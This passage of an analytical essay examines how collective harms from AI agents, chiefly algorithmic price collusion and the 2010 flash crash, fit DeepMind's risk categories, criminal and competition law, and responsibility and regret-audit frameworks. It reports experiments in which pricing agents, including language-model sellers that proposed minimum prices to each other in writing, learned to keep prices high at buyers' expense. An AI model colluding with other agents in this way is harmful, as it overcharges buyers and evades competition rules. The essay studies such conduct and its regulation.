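But an unfamiliar partner is no better aligned than the old one, so it is an imperfect example of the change that Shah and colleagues describe. A rival that always charges the competitive price is a better example, because a strict safety control could make a seller do that. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched their agents with such a rival, and the collusion index averaged 0.12.

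If the agents keep learning, a new partner only delays the harm. Eschenbaum and colleagues and Calvano and colleagues both found that new pairs that kept learning recovered much of their extra profit. But a rival that stays at the competitive price should prevent the harm permanently. The most profitable reply to that price in any one round is to charge it too, and because the rival's price never changes, the agent has no reason to consider later rounds. With two sellers, one lasting safety control is therefore enough, and the harm is not structural.

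Controlling one seller achieves less when there are more sellers. The results below assume that one seller always charges the competitive price while all the others collude perfectly. They follow from the demand formula, but none of the pricing studies reports them. The last column compares the buyers' loss with what they would lose if every seller colluded.

| Number of sellers | Competitive price | Price of the other sellers | Share of the loss that remains |
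|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 15% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.68 | 35% |

The definition treats prevention as all or nothing, but these cases are a matter of degree. It is unclear whether a control has prevented the harm if a fifth or a third of it remains. Perfect collusion is also a pessimistic assumption. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers earned 85 per cent of the possible extra profit, three earned 64 per cent and four earned 56 per cent. Some of this decline came from too little exploration, since three sellers reached about 75 per cent when they explored more. When a firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, the share dropped below 60 per cent, but some extra profit remained.

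With language models, the result depends on which seller one replaces and with what. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four DeepSeek sellers captured 24 per cent of the extra profit, but two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers captured 73 per cent, about the same as four Gemini sellers. Replacing half of the Gemini sellers with DeepSeek therefore did not reduce the extra profit, though buyers did better because the average price fell from 2.29 to 1.82. These experiments changed the model but not its alignment or safety controls, so they are only indirect evidence. A direct test should be possible. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities could obtain firms' pricing algorithms and run them in a simulated copy of the industry, where investigators could change one seller at a time.

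The 2010 crash is harder to judge because nobody can rerun it. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund could have sold its contracts as one block, handed them to a broker or managed the sale itself. Each option would have changed one party's behaviour. If a slower sale would have prevented the crash, it was not structural, even though thousands of traders took part, but it may have been structural if other investors' selling would have caused it anyway.

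This is a strange place to draw the line, because it makes a harm structural when the parties are replaceable rather than when they interact closely. Two colluding sellers depend on each other, so changing one of them is enough to end the collusion, and the harm doesn't count as structural.

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) models a harm that could pass the test more easily. Many investment funds borrow money to buy the same assets. When prices fall, a fund may have to sell some of its holdings to stay within its borrowing limit. Its sales push prices down further and can force other funds to sell too. If many funds are close to their limits, making one more cautious may change very little.

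### Too fast and too widespread

Under the later definition, a risk is structural only if there is plenty of time to counteract its cause. The 2010 flash crash lasted about half an hour, and its steepest fall took only minutes, so it was too fast to be structural in this sense.

The crash does not fit the definition of a mistake either. Shah and colleagues require a mistake to be short enough for the surroundings to stay roughly constant, but the crash changed the surroundings as it went on. Chilton describes arbitrageurs moving to other trading venues and widespread disruption within minutes. A program that began by selling to willing buyers was soon selling into a market with hardly any left. Conditions can change a lot in a few minutes when thousands of programs react to each other in fractions of a second.

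One could reply that the cause existed long before the crash. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* mentions anecdotal evidence that there may be over a dozen smaller crashes every day, which suggests a lasting weakness in how markets work. Regulators have had years to deal with that weakness. Paulin and colleagues studied how much time regulators would have to intervene while a crash spreads, and their results suggest that precautions may work better than reactions.

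But almost any sudden harm has older causes. The transmission line in DeepMind's example had presumably needed maintenance for some time before the grid agent overloaded it, and Shah and colleagues still call that outage a mistake. It is hard to see why the state of the market should make the crash structural when the state of the line does not make the outage structural.

How much time is needed also depends on who has to act. A regulator could do little in a few minutes, whereas the Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard seems to have halted the fall in the E-mini by pausing trading for five seconds. Shah and colleagues do not say whether enough time for a machine to respond would count.

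Price collusion can be slow enough to meet the condition. Margins at German petrol stations rose over about two years, which Frick notes is consistent with an earlier study of human collusion. Collusion can also be fast. Claude sellers settled on a common price within 10 to 15 rounds, which would take about two weeks if prices changed daily and less than a day if they changed hourly. The same agents, with the same knowledge, could therefore cause harm slowly or quickly depending on how often a shop changes its prices.

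### A defence of the scheme

Shah and colleagues have a good reply to much of this criticism. They use their risk areas mainly to group harms with similar remedies, and they warn that the areas overlap and leave gaps. Such a grouping can still be useful if a few cases fit it poorly, particularly since the paper is about severe harm to humanity, and neither a high retail price nor a half-hour crash is nearly that severe.

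They would also have little trouble classifying these cases, because they expect most failures to align many AI systems with many people to be primarily structural risks. Two pricing agents that each do exactly what their own firm wants and still harm buyers are a clear example of such a failure. An overview figure in the paper describes structural risks more simply, as harms from multi-agent dynamics "where no single agent is at fault". This description has no condition about time or single changes, so it fits both the crash and a pair of colluding sellers fairly well.

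The rest of the paper is also relevant to structural risks. Shah and colleagues expect that if developers learn to align models with any chosen target, governments will be able to make models follow rules that are hard to state precisely. A rule against keeping prices above the competitive level might be one such rule.

This is probably the best way to read the scheme, but it means that the knowledge test does little to determine how a collective harm is classified. On this reading, the crash is structural because it came from the interaction of many agents, and it would remain at least partly structural even if some of the programs had seen it coming. The reading also drops the stricter conditions in both definitions of structural risk, since it includes two-seller collusion, which one change could prevent, and a crash that left almost no time to respond. The remaining condition is that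 no single agent is at fault, and applying it still requires deciding when an agent that knew nothing is at fault.

The warning about overlaps and gaps is also less useful for gaps. Shah and colleagues can combine remedies from two areas when a harm belongs to both, but they have none to combine when it belongs to no area, and they leave remedies for purely structural harms to future work. Someone who already knew how to prevent a crash could group it with other harms that have the same remedy, but they wouldn't need the definitions to do that.

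## How the law treats harm that nobody knew about

Courts have long had to decide when people are to blame for harm they didn't know about. Criminal lawyers use a scale of mental states, whereas DeepMind's scheme only distinguishes knowing from not knowing. Price-fixing law, the field closest to the pricing agents, depends mainly on whether sellers reached an understanding, so learning algorithms can probably keep prices high without breaking it.

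### Four states of mind

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for states revising their criminal law. The Code distinguishes four states of mind. Suppose a factory manager releases waste into a river and the fish die.

| State of mind | The manager |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to kill the fish |
| Knowledge | Is aware that the fish are practically certain to die |
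| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the fish, and disregards it |
| Negligence | Is not aware of such a risk, but should be |

Recklessness and criminal negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. In civil claims for compensation, negligence usually means only a lack of reasonable care.

The scale roughly fits the four grades of knowledge. If an agent were a person, it would count as knowing about a harm that it could report and considered practically certain. It would be reckless if it saw a serious risk and went ahead. Negligence is the closest match when the agent could have derived the harm but didn't. The scale fits worst when a probe can find the harm but the agent would not mention it, because the code requires awareness, and information in a model's activations does not obviously count as awareness.

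DeepMind's scheme has no separate category for recklessness. An agent that saw a 40 per cent chance of harm and carried on did not know that harm would follow, so the short definition of misalignment would classify it the same way as an agent that had no way of seeing the harm coming.

No AI agent can be guilty in any of these ways, because it has no legal personhood and, in law, no mind that could be guilty (Krook 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). The question is then whether the people behind the agent are guilty, and they may not have known much either. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user's general instruction shows neither knowledge of the copying nor a deliberate effort to avoid knowing.

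Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts use the AI system's features as evidence. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. This evidence would help courts trace fault to developers and users, not to the AI. But a model can predict things that its developer never thought of, so its predictions are weak evidence of what the developer foresaw.

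The developer of a pricing program is easier to blame than the shopkeeper who buys it. Since Calvano and colleagues published their results in 2020, a specialist who releases a profit-seeking learning algorithm into a market with few sellers can hardly claim that high prices were unforeseeable. Ignoring that risk after considering it looks like recklessness, and never considering it looks more like negligence. However, Frick's experiments show that the outcome depends heavily on the learning method, so a developer may be able to foresee that some such programs will keep prices high without knowing whether a particular one will.

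Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court applied this test to a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. A developer might meet the test if its first trial suggested collusion and it cancelled the second to avoid having proof, but a developer that never thought of running a trial would not.

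### Why matching high prices are usually lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts have come to require an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) explains that colluding firms typically communicate, then adopt strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones, and then charge high prices. Only the communication is illegal, so sellers that arrive at these strategies by watching each other's prices have broken no law.

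Judges do not regard this as desirable. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that a remedy was close to impossible to devise, because a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. It is also hard to tell collusion from competition. If one petrol station raises its price and another matches it, they may be colluding, or the wholesale price may have gone up for both. Courts therefore look for evidence that the firms did not act independently, which nearly always means evidence of communication.

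Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to Section 1, also covers "concerted practices", which need not amount to an agreement. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the Court of Justice defined these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. British law has the same basic requirement. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that this leaves a gap when firms unwittingly let self-learning systems coordinate their prices.

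### Harrington's proposed ban

Harrington gives two reasons why firms whose algorithms learn to collude would escape the Sherman Act. If the programs use only ordinary market data, such as past prices, there is no act of communication. There is also no mutual understanding between the managers, because each adopted a program independently and did not foresee that the programs would collude. Harrington doubts that a court would find that understanding in the programs themselves, since each would have to understand that the other program was charging a high price because it expected the same in return.

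Harrington quotes an opposing view from a 2017 article by Gosselin and colleagues, that programmers could always have built in compliance with the Act. Harrington replies that compliance only means not communicating, and that these programs already comply. That seems right for Q-learning sellers, but the argument would not protect agents like those in Anthropic's game, which proposed minimum prices to each other in writing. A company can be liable for price-fixing by employees even when they disobey its instructions, and a court might extend this rule to agents.

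Harrington would close the gap by banning certain pricing algorithms outright. Courts focus on communication because they cannot look inside a manager's head, but investigators can inspect or test a program.

His example is a market with two sellers and two prices. Each seller earns 4 per round if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. A seller that undercuts earns 6 and leaves its rival with 1. If the rival responds to any undercutting by charging the low price forever, the undercutter earns 6 once and 2 in every later round, instead of a steady 4. A seller then does better to keep its price high if it values profit in the next round more than half as much as profit now. In this market, the ban would cover every algorithm whose price depends on the rival's earlier prices, so no permitted algorithm could threaten to punish undercutting.

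Real sellers have good reasons to watch their rivals' prices, so a practical ban would have to be narrower. Harrington measures how well a ban separates the two kinds of algorithm by a likelihood ratio:

LR = (share of collusive algorithms that it covers) / (share of competitive algorithms that it covers)

In a hypothetical example, suppose a ban covers 80 per cent of collusive algorithms and 4 per cent of competitive ones, a ratio of 20 to 1. If 50 out of 1,000 firms use collusive algorithms, investigators would catch 40 of them, along with 38 of the 950 innocent firms. Even a ban with a high ratio can therefore lead to many false accusations when collusion is rare.

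Harrington is optimistic about finding a good ban because the legitimate benefits of pricing software, such as better estimates of demand and faster responses to changes in cost, don't depend on influencing rivals. Researchers would run many algorithms in simulated markets and look for properties that the algorithms have when prices end up high but not when prices stay competitive. They would then repeat the simulations without the algorithms that have those properties and check that prices fell. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission might enforce such a ban under its existing power over unfair methods of competition.

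Some objections to Harrington's ban are practical. Investigators can read a Q-learning table, but they would have to test a neural network by feeding it many combinations of prices and costs. The program may also have changed since the period under suspicion. Harrington acknowledges these problems and thinks research could overcome them. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Brave new world of robot cartels* (2017) objects to punishing companies simply for designing such technology, which it compares to sentencing a gun manufacturer for a murder. This objection is weaker against Harrington's ban, which would apply to firms that use a prohibited algorithm to set prices.

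Later experiments raise a more serious difficulty. The ban is based on the assumption that punishment keeps prices high, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found agents that punished price cuts and could still have profited from better-planned cuts. The sellers that Baek and colleagues studied could reach the monopoly price while ignoring their rivals completely, so a ban on punishment would miss them. Harrington's simulations should reveal such failures before a ban takes effect, but they might also show that no property of a single algorithm reliably distinguishes collusion from competition.

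### New rules for shared pricing software

Recent American measures have mostly addressed a different problem, in which competitors use the same software that draws on data from all of them. In 2024, for example, the federal government sued RealPage, which sends landlords daily rent recommendations. Critics said that its use of landlords' confidential data pushed rents up.

RealPage and the Justice Department settled in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025), but it accepted a monitor for three years (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms. The software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train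 RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). Other states have told the court that the settlement doesn't affect their own claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

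California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and coercing others into following its recommendations. It also makes cases easier to start. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action, although the claimant must still prove the conspiracy later.

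Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes that the amendments do not cover a firm's own algorithm that uses only the firm's own data. The definition of a common pricing algorithm, as worded, also excludes a program that tracks rivals' prices but has only one user. Two shops that ask the same language model to set prices, and show it each other's prices, might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would not be breaking this law without a conspiracy or coercion.

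New York went further, though only for rents. Its law, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7882* (2025), prohibits anyone from "knowingly or with reckless disregard" facilitating an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by supplying software that coordinates them. Under a second provision, which the law firm Rosenberg & Estis reproduces, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such software's recommendations counts as having made an unlawful agreement. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that landlords ever communicated.

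On 29 September 2026 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, blocked the landlord provision while RealPage's challenge continues. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the court regarded the recommendations as commercial speech and thought the provision would probably fail the constitutional test for restricting such speech. The court called the decision a close one. New York has asked it to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

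| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Target | Does it reach independent learning agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | Approved | One supplier's use of landlords' private data | No |
| California's AB 325 | In force since 1 January | Shared software that uses competitor data | Only with a conspiracy or coercion |
| New York's rent law | Landlord provision blocked for now | Software that coordinates landlords | No |

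All three measures concern software that firms knowingly adopt. A landlord may not understand the model but knows that it exists, and perhaps that competitors use it too. By contrast, two sellers using separate Q-learning programs share only the market. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms are responsible for illegal pricing even when an algorithm determined the price. Firms therefore can't excuse themselves by blaming the algorithm, but an authority must still show that there was an agreement or a concerted practice.

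### Adding up what employees know

A company can also seem to know something that none of its employees knows. In the 1980s American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than this by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports at the time, and prosecutors charged it with wilfully breaking the law.

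In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved a trial judge's instruction that the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. Under that instruction, if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court reasoned that companies divide duties and information into small parts, and should not escape liability by doing so.

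This is close to treating distributed knowledge as the company's own. But the jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, and there was evidence against individuals. One witness testified that the head teller knew the withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to file because the man was a good customer. The case therefore gives weaker support than the instruction alone would for convicting a company when no individual is guilty.

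Later courts have been reluctant to go that far. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, an appeals court looked for the required state of mind in the officials who made or approved a statement, not in the combined knowledge of all employees. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court rejected collective knowledge as a way of proving that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. Relying on collective knowledge could make a company liable for fraud when different employees knew different facts but nobody had put them together.

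Courts can sometimes infer that somebody knew without identifying the person. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million sport utility vehicles in a year when it had sold none. The inference still relies on one person's knowledge, because someone senior enough to approve the announcement must have known it was false.

The doctrine might help where one company runs many agents that each have part of the relevant information, if courts were willing to treat agents' knowledge as they treat employees' knowledge. It would not help against the two Amazon booksellers, because their pricing factors belonged to different firms and neither firm's combined knowledge would have included both.

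### A seller that receives notice

Suppose two language-model agents with different owners are sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, and both charge 1.775. Neither has any information that this is above the competitive price. Buyers lose 0.27 per round. A regulator then tells the first agent that its pricing and its rival's together keep prices high, and includes the calculation. The agent understands the message and keeps charging 1.775.

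| | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' loss per round | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DeepMind's short definition | Not misalignment | Misalignment, if the developer objects |
| DeepMind's precise definition | Depends on the agent's reason for its price | The same, unless its reason has changed |
| Model Penal Code, if the agent were a person | Negligence at most | Knowledge, or recklessness if it has real doubts |
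| US price-fixing law | No agreement | No agreement |

The harm is the same, but the classification changes under the short definition. It need not change under the precise definition, because an agent that kept its price up to avoid a price war before the notice may still be doing so for that reason. Even if the real reason is indifference to buyers, the agent was indifferent before the notice too.

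The flip has some merit. Before the notice, information might have been enough to end the harm, but afterwards it clearly isn't, so someone has to change the agent's goals or restrict its prices. The agent also has a real choice, because it could immediately reduce the buyers' loss from 0.27 to 0.10 by charging the competitive price on its own. An overseer can therefore learn something useful about the agent from the notice, although buyers can't learn from it how much they are losing.

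A Q-learning seller could not process the notice, since its only inputs are last round's prices, but its owner could read it. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, it would be difficult to establish liability just because people watch such programs' prices and aim to maximise profit, without evidence that those people communicated. A notice to one owner would not provide that evidence.

The legal result can differ when a message reaches both sellers. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had sent travel agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3 per cent. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting or reporting the matter. A regulator's warning would not have this effect, because it does not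 invite collusion. The court also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, so agencies that ignored their messages were in a better position than those that read them.

### The advantage of staying uninformed

A legal test based on knowledge can reward developers for staying ignorant. They could leave information about buyers out of an agent's inputs, delete its logs, or avoid running probes and simulations. Suppose a simulation costs $20,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing that a program would collude and overcharge buyers by $1 million. A developer who runs it pays $20,000 and may then have to give up a profitable program or be liable for knowingly using it. Skipping the simulation avoids both the expense and that choice, and the developer would not count as wilfully blind, because they don't believe that collusion is highly probable.

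A "should have known" standard reverses the incentive. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Here the expected harm is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, five times the cost of the simulation. If the simulation would have led the developer to correct the program, skipping it was negligent, and ignorance is no defence.

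But this only works where the developer has a duty to avoid the harm. American law generally lets a seller charge whatever it likes, so a buyer cannot sue because the seller carelessly let its prices rise. Lawmakers would have to create a duty to prevent that. New York's "reckless disregard" standard is a limited step, since it covers landlords who ignore a known risk but not those who are careless. Krook would go beyond negligence and make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, whatever they knew.

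Foreseeability is also harder to judge when the harm depends on other people's agents. In Kohli's two markets, a 1 per cent fall in prices grows to 1.8 per cent if the loop gain is 0.45 and to 10 per cent if it is 0.9. If ten equal platforms run the agents and one drops its automatic selling rule, the gain falls by a tenth, to 0.405 or 0.81, and the total fall becomes 1.7 or 5.3 per cent. The same precaution therefore prevents 0.14 percentage points of the fall in the first market and 4.7 in the second. By Hand's formula, the precaution might be excessive in the first market and obviously necessary in the second, and the platform can't tell which market it is in. But if a supervisor estimated and published the gain, a platform that kept its rule could no longer easily claim that the consequences were unforeseeable.

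## Classifying collective harm without asking who knew

A collective harm could be classified by where it arose, who contributed to it, what prices the agents charged, or what would stop it. None of these classifications depends on what any agent knew. Developers can arrange not to know what their agents are doing, but it is harder for them to hide these facts.

### Where the harm arises

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases and identified 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI caused harm. A language model labelled each incident using a written codebook, and the researchers checked samples of its labels against those of a human coder and a second model.

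One of the labels is the layer at which the harm first arose. The capability layer covers harm from a system's own outputs, such as an error or a biased decision. The human-interaction layer covers harm that arises where people use or encounter the system, as in deception or over-reliance. The systemic layer covers harm that arises in the wider systems around the AI, such as markets, institutions or the environment. The codebook includes the rule "A harm that exists only in aggregate is systemic."

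The main analysis covers 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed risk reports with the SEC both before and after. The researchers set aside seven of these and classified 1,107 at the capability layer, 472 at the human-interaction layer and 315 as systemic. A single system can also harm a market or an institution, so the 315 are not a count of aggregate harms. In one of the paper's examples, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. That could be systemic even if no second AI system was involved.

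The 2010 crash is clearly systemic under these rules. Price collusion probably is too, although its harm does not exist only in aggregate, since one seller alone charging 1.775 costs buyers 0.10 per round. The classification is the same whether or not the sellers know about the harm.

But a collective harm can drop out of the data before anyone labels it. When Allmendinger and colleagues grouped news reports into incidents, they separated reports of the same harm by different actors, so stories about two shops with high prices would become two incidents, each involving one expensive shop. The databases also rely on media coverage, so they may miss a slow rise in petrol stations' margins. The researchers deliberately left out warnings and counted only harm that had happened. This excludes the OECD monitor entry *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), which concerns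 something that "could plausibly lead to" harm.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. Only 7 per cent of those classifications mention risks from several AI agents. For each risk, the repository records separately who causes it (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. "Other" covers interactions between humans and AI as well as unclear cases, and makes up 21 per cent of the coded risks.

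Keeping these entries separate is useful because the harm can stay in the same category when a regulator tells a seller that it is overcharging. Only the entry for intent changes. However, Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the fishing crews who foresee the collapse of the stock would count as intending it. Whoever fills in the entry for intent must therefore still find out what the agent expected, though the other entries don't require this. The scheme also has no rule for cases where only one of two sellers expects the harm.

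Neither scheme tells a regulator which seller or trader to approach. For that, one has to know who contributed.

### Who contributed to it

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility by asking what would have happened if some of the agents had acted differently. For any group of agents, let v be the probability of the harm if the group's members behave as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. With two agents, the first one's share is

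½ × [v(agent 1) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(agent 2)]

This is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the amount an agent adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join.

Suppose the harm is that both sellers' prices stay high, and either seller could end it by charging the competitive price. Then v(both) is 1 and the other values are 0, because any seller outside the group would charge the competitive price. Each seller's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

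Suppose that two factories each release enough waste to kill all the fish in a river. Then v is 1 for each factory alone and for both together, so each factory's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, which is again ½. A test of whether one change would have prevented the harm, like the one in DeepMind's first definition of structural risk, gives opposite answers in the two cases, because changing one seller ends the high prices but changing one factory doesn't save the fish. Mu and Najib's measure avoids the odd result that nobody is responsible for a harm because it had more than one sufficient cause.

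The shares also depend on what each agent was able to do. In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving vehicles approach an icy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The first vehicle's share of responsibility for the crash is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the chance of a crash would still have been 0.12 if both had braked.

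Trained Q-learning sellers fit this framework well because it assumes that each agent chooses its action from the current state alone, as a seller with a frozen Q-table does. The framework assigns half to each of two such sellers, and it would do the same for two sellers that openly agreed on the same prices. Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to capture moral responsibility, which is a good reason not to read the numbers as blame.

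The 2010 crash is much harder to analyze. Ten traders can form 1,024 groups, and thousands of traders can form far too many to list. Calculating each value of v also requires knowing how the market would have moved if certain traders had behaved differently. People have been arguing about this since 2010 for the mutual fund alone.

### A theorem about unassigned responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, put a knowledge condition back in and argue that responsibility then sometimes cannot be fully assigned. They require four things of any division of responsibility:

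- Only agents that causally contributed to the outcome get a share.
- No agent's share is larger than the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome.
- At least one agent's share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups of humans and AI agents that influence each other in a loop. An agent's autonomy, Λ, is the extent to which it acts outside human approval multiplied by the extent to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ belongs to the least autonomous AI agent in it. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares can add up to at most

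n × (1 − Λ)

which is less than 1 whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/n. In an invented trading system with a loop of three and Λ = 0.7, the shares reach only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A tenth of the responsibility then belongs to nobody.

The assumptions exclude several of the main cases. Every relevant loop must include a human, so they don't cover two pricing programs running without one. Disturbances must also die out as they travel round the loop, which excludes the runaway book price on Amazon and any crash while its loop gain is 1 or more.

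The argument that outcomes are hard to predict also has a problem, because an agent may know nothing about another agent's private beliefs and still easily predict an outcome that happens often. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, nearly every pair of Q-learning agents ended up with high prices, so anyone who had read the results could have predicted this for a new pair. The limit of 1 − Λ therefore seems to fail for outcomes that happen nearly every time.

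The conditions also conflict in cases without AI or loops. Suppose one person, acting alone, takes a 10 per cent risk of starting a fire, and the fire breaks out. That person's share must be 1, because nobody else contributed, but cannot be more than 0.1. Most people would say that the person is responsible for the fire. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases by assuming that, below their threshold, the contributors' predictive abilities add up to at least 1.

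The theorem leaves room to hold someone responsible for what groups of AI agents do. At most, it shows that one cannot limit each share by foresight and also assign all responsibility to individuals. The law often does neither. Courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, and Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems but say this checks only that the model is consistent with itself, and nobody has yet measured Λ in a real trading firm.

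### Auditing a seller's own prices

Competition authorities could examine how each seller behaved instead of asking who was responsible. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that uses the prices a seller's algorithm charged and the sales it made, and does not depend on what the seller knew or intended.

The test measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned per round by consistently replacing its prices with better ones:

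regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [profit from σ(p_t) − profit from p_t]

T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, and Σ adds up the differences over all rounds. A replacement rule might be "whenever you charged 1.775, charge 1.62 instead". The rivals' prices stay as they were.

This example uses the same market as Calvano and colleagues but allows only three prices. The table shows a seller's profit per round for each combination of prices.

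| Seller's price | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.62 | Rival charges 1.775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| 1.62 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.353 |
| 1.775 | 0.163 | 0.237 | 0.322 |

Suppose both sellers charge 1.473 in 20 rounds and 1.775 in the next 80. In the first 20 rounds, neither seller could have earned more by charging a different price. In the other 80, each would have earned 0.353 per round instead of 0.322 by charging 1.62 while its rival stayed at 1.775. Each seller's average regret per round is therefore 0.8 × 0.031 = 0.025. A seller that competes should bring its regret close to zero as it learns, so one whose regret stays at 0.025 would fail a strict enough audit.

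The replacement rule can treat each price separately. A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned from one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can recognise customers who will not pay much and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the weaker measure shows no problem. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, which the stricter measure detects.

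Regret is calculated as if a rival would not have reacted to a different price, so a seller that keeps its price high because it fears a price war fails the audit. Hartline and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately, because they regard prices that depend on expected retaliation as collusive. A Q-learning seller that never discovered the benefit of a lower price also fails. Applying the audit therefore doesn't require settling the dispute over whether Q-learning sellers punish each other or just stopped experimenting.

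The test also fails sellers that are merely bad at pricing, such as the four GPT sellers that charged more than a monopolist would and lost money as a result. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think it is reasonable to require every seller to use an algorithm that performs as well as known ones whose regret approaches zero whatever the other sellers do.

### What a pass guarantees

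If every seller's regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by changing its price, given what its own price reveals about the others'. In the three-price market, the only such equilibrium is for every seller to charge the competitive price, 1.473. Charging 1.62 always earns more than 1.775, so sellers with no regret stop charging 1.775. Once nobody charges 1.775, charging 1.473 always earns more than 1.62. Two sellers that both pass on their true costs must therefore end up charging 1.473 almost all the time.

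One seller's pass guarantees much less. Suppose the rival always charges 1.775 and the seller always charges 1.62. The seller has no regret because 1.62 is its best reply, yet both prices are above the competitive level and both sellers earn more than the competitive profit of 0.223. The rival would fail, with a regret of 0.282 − 0.237 = 0.045, so an audit would reveal the problem only if it included the rival.

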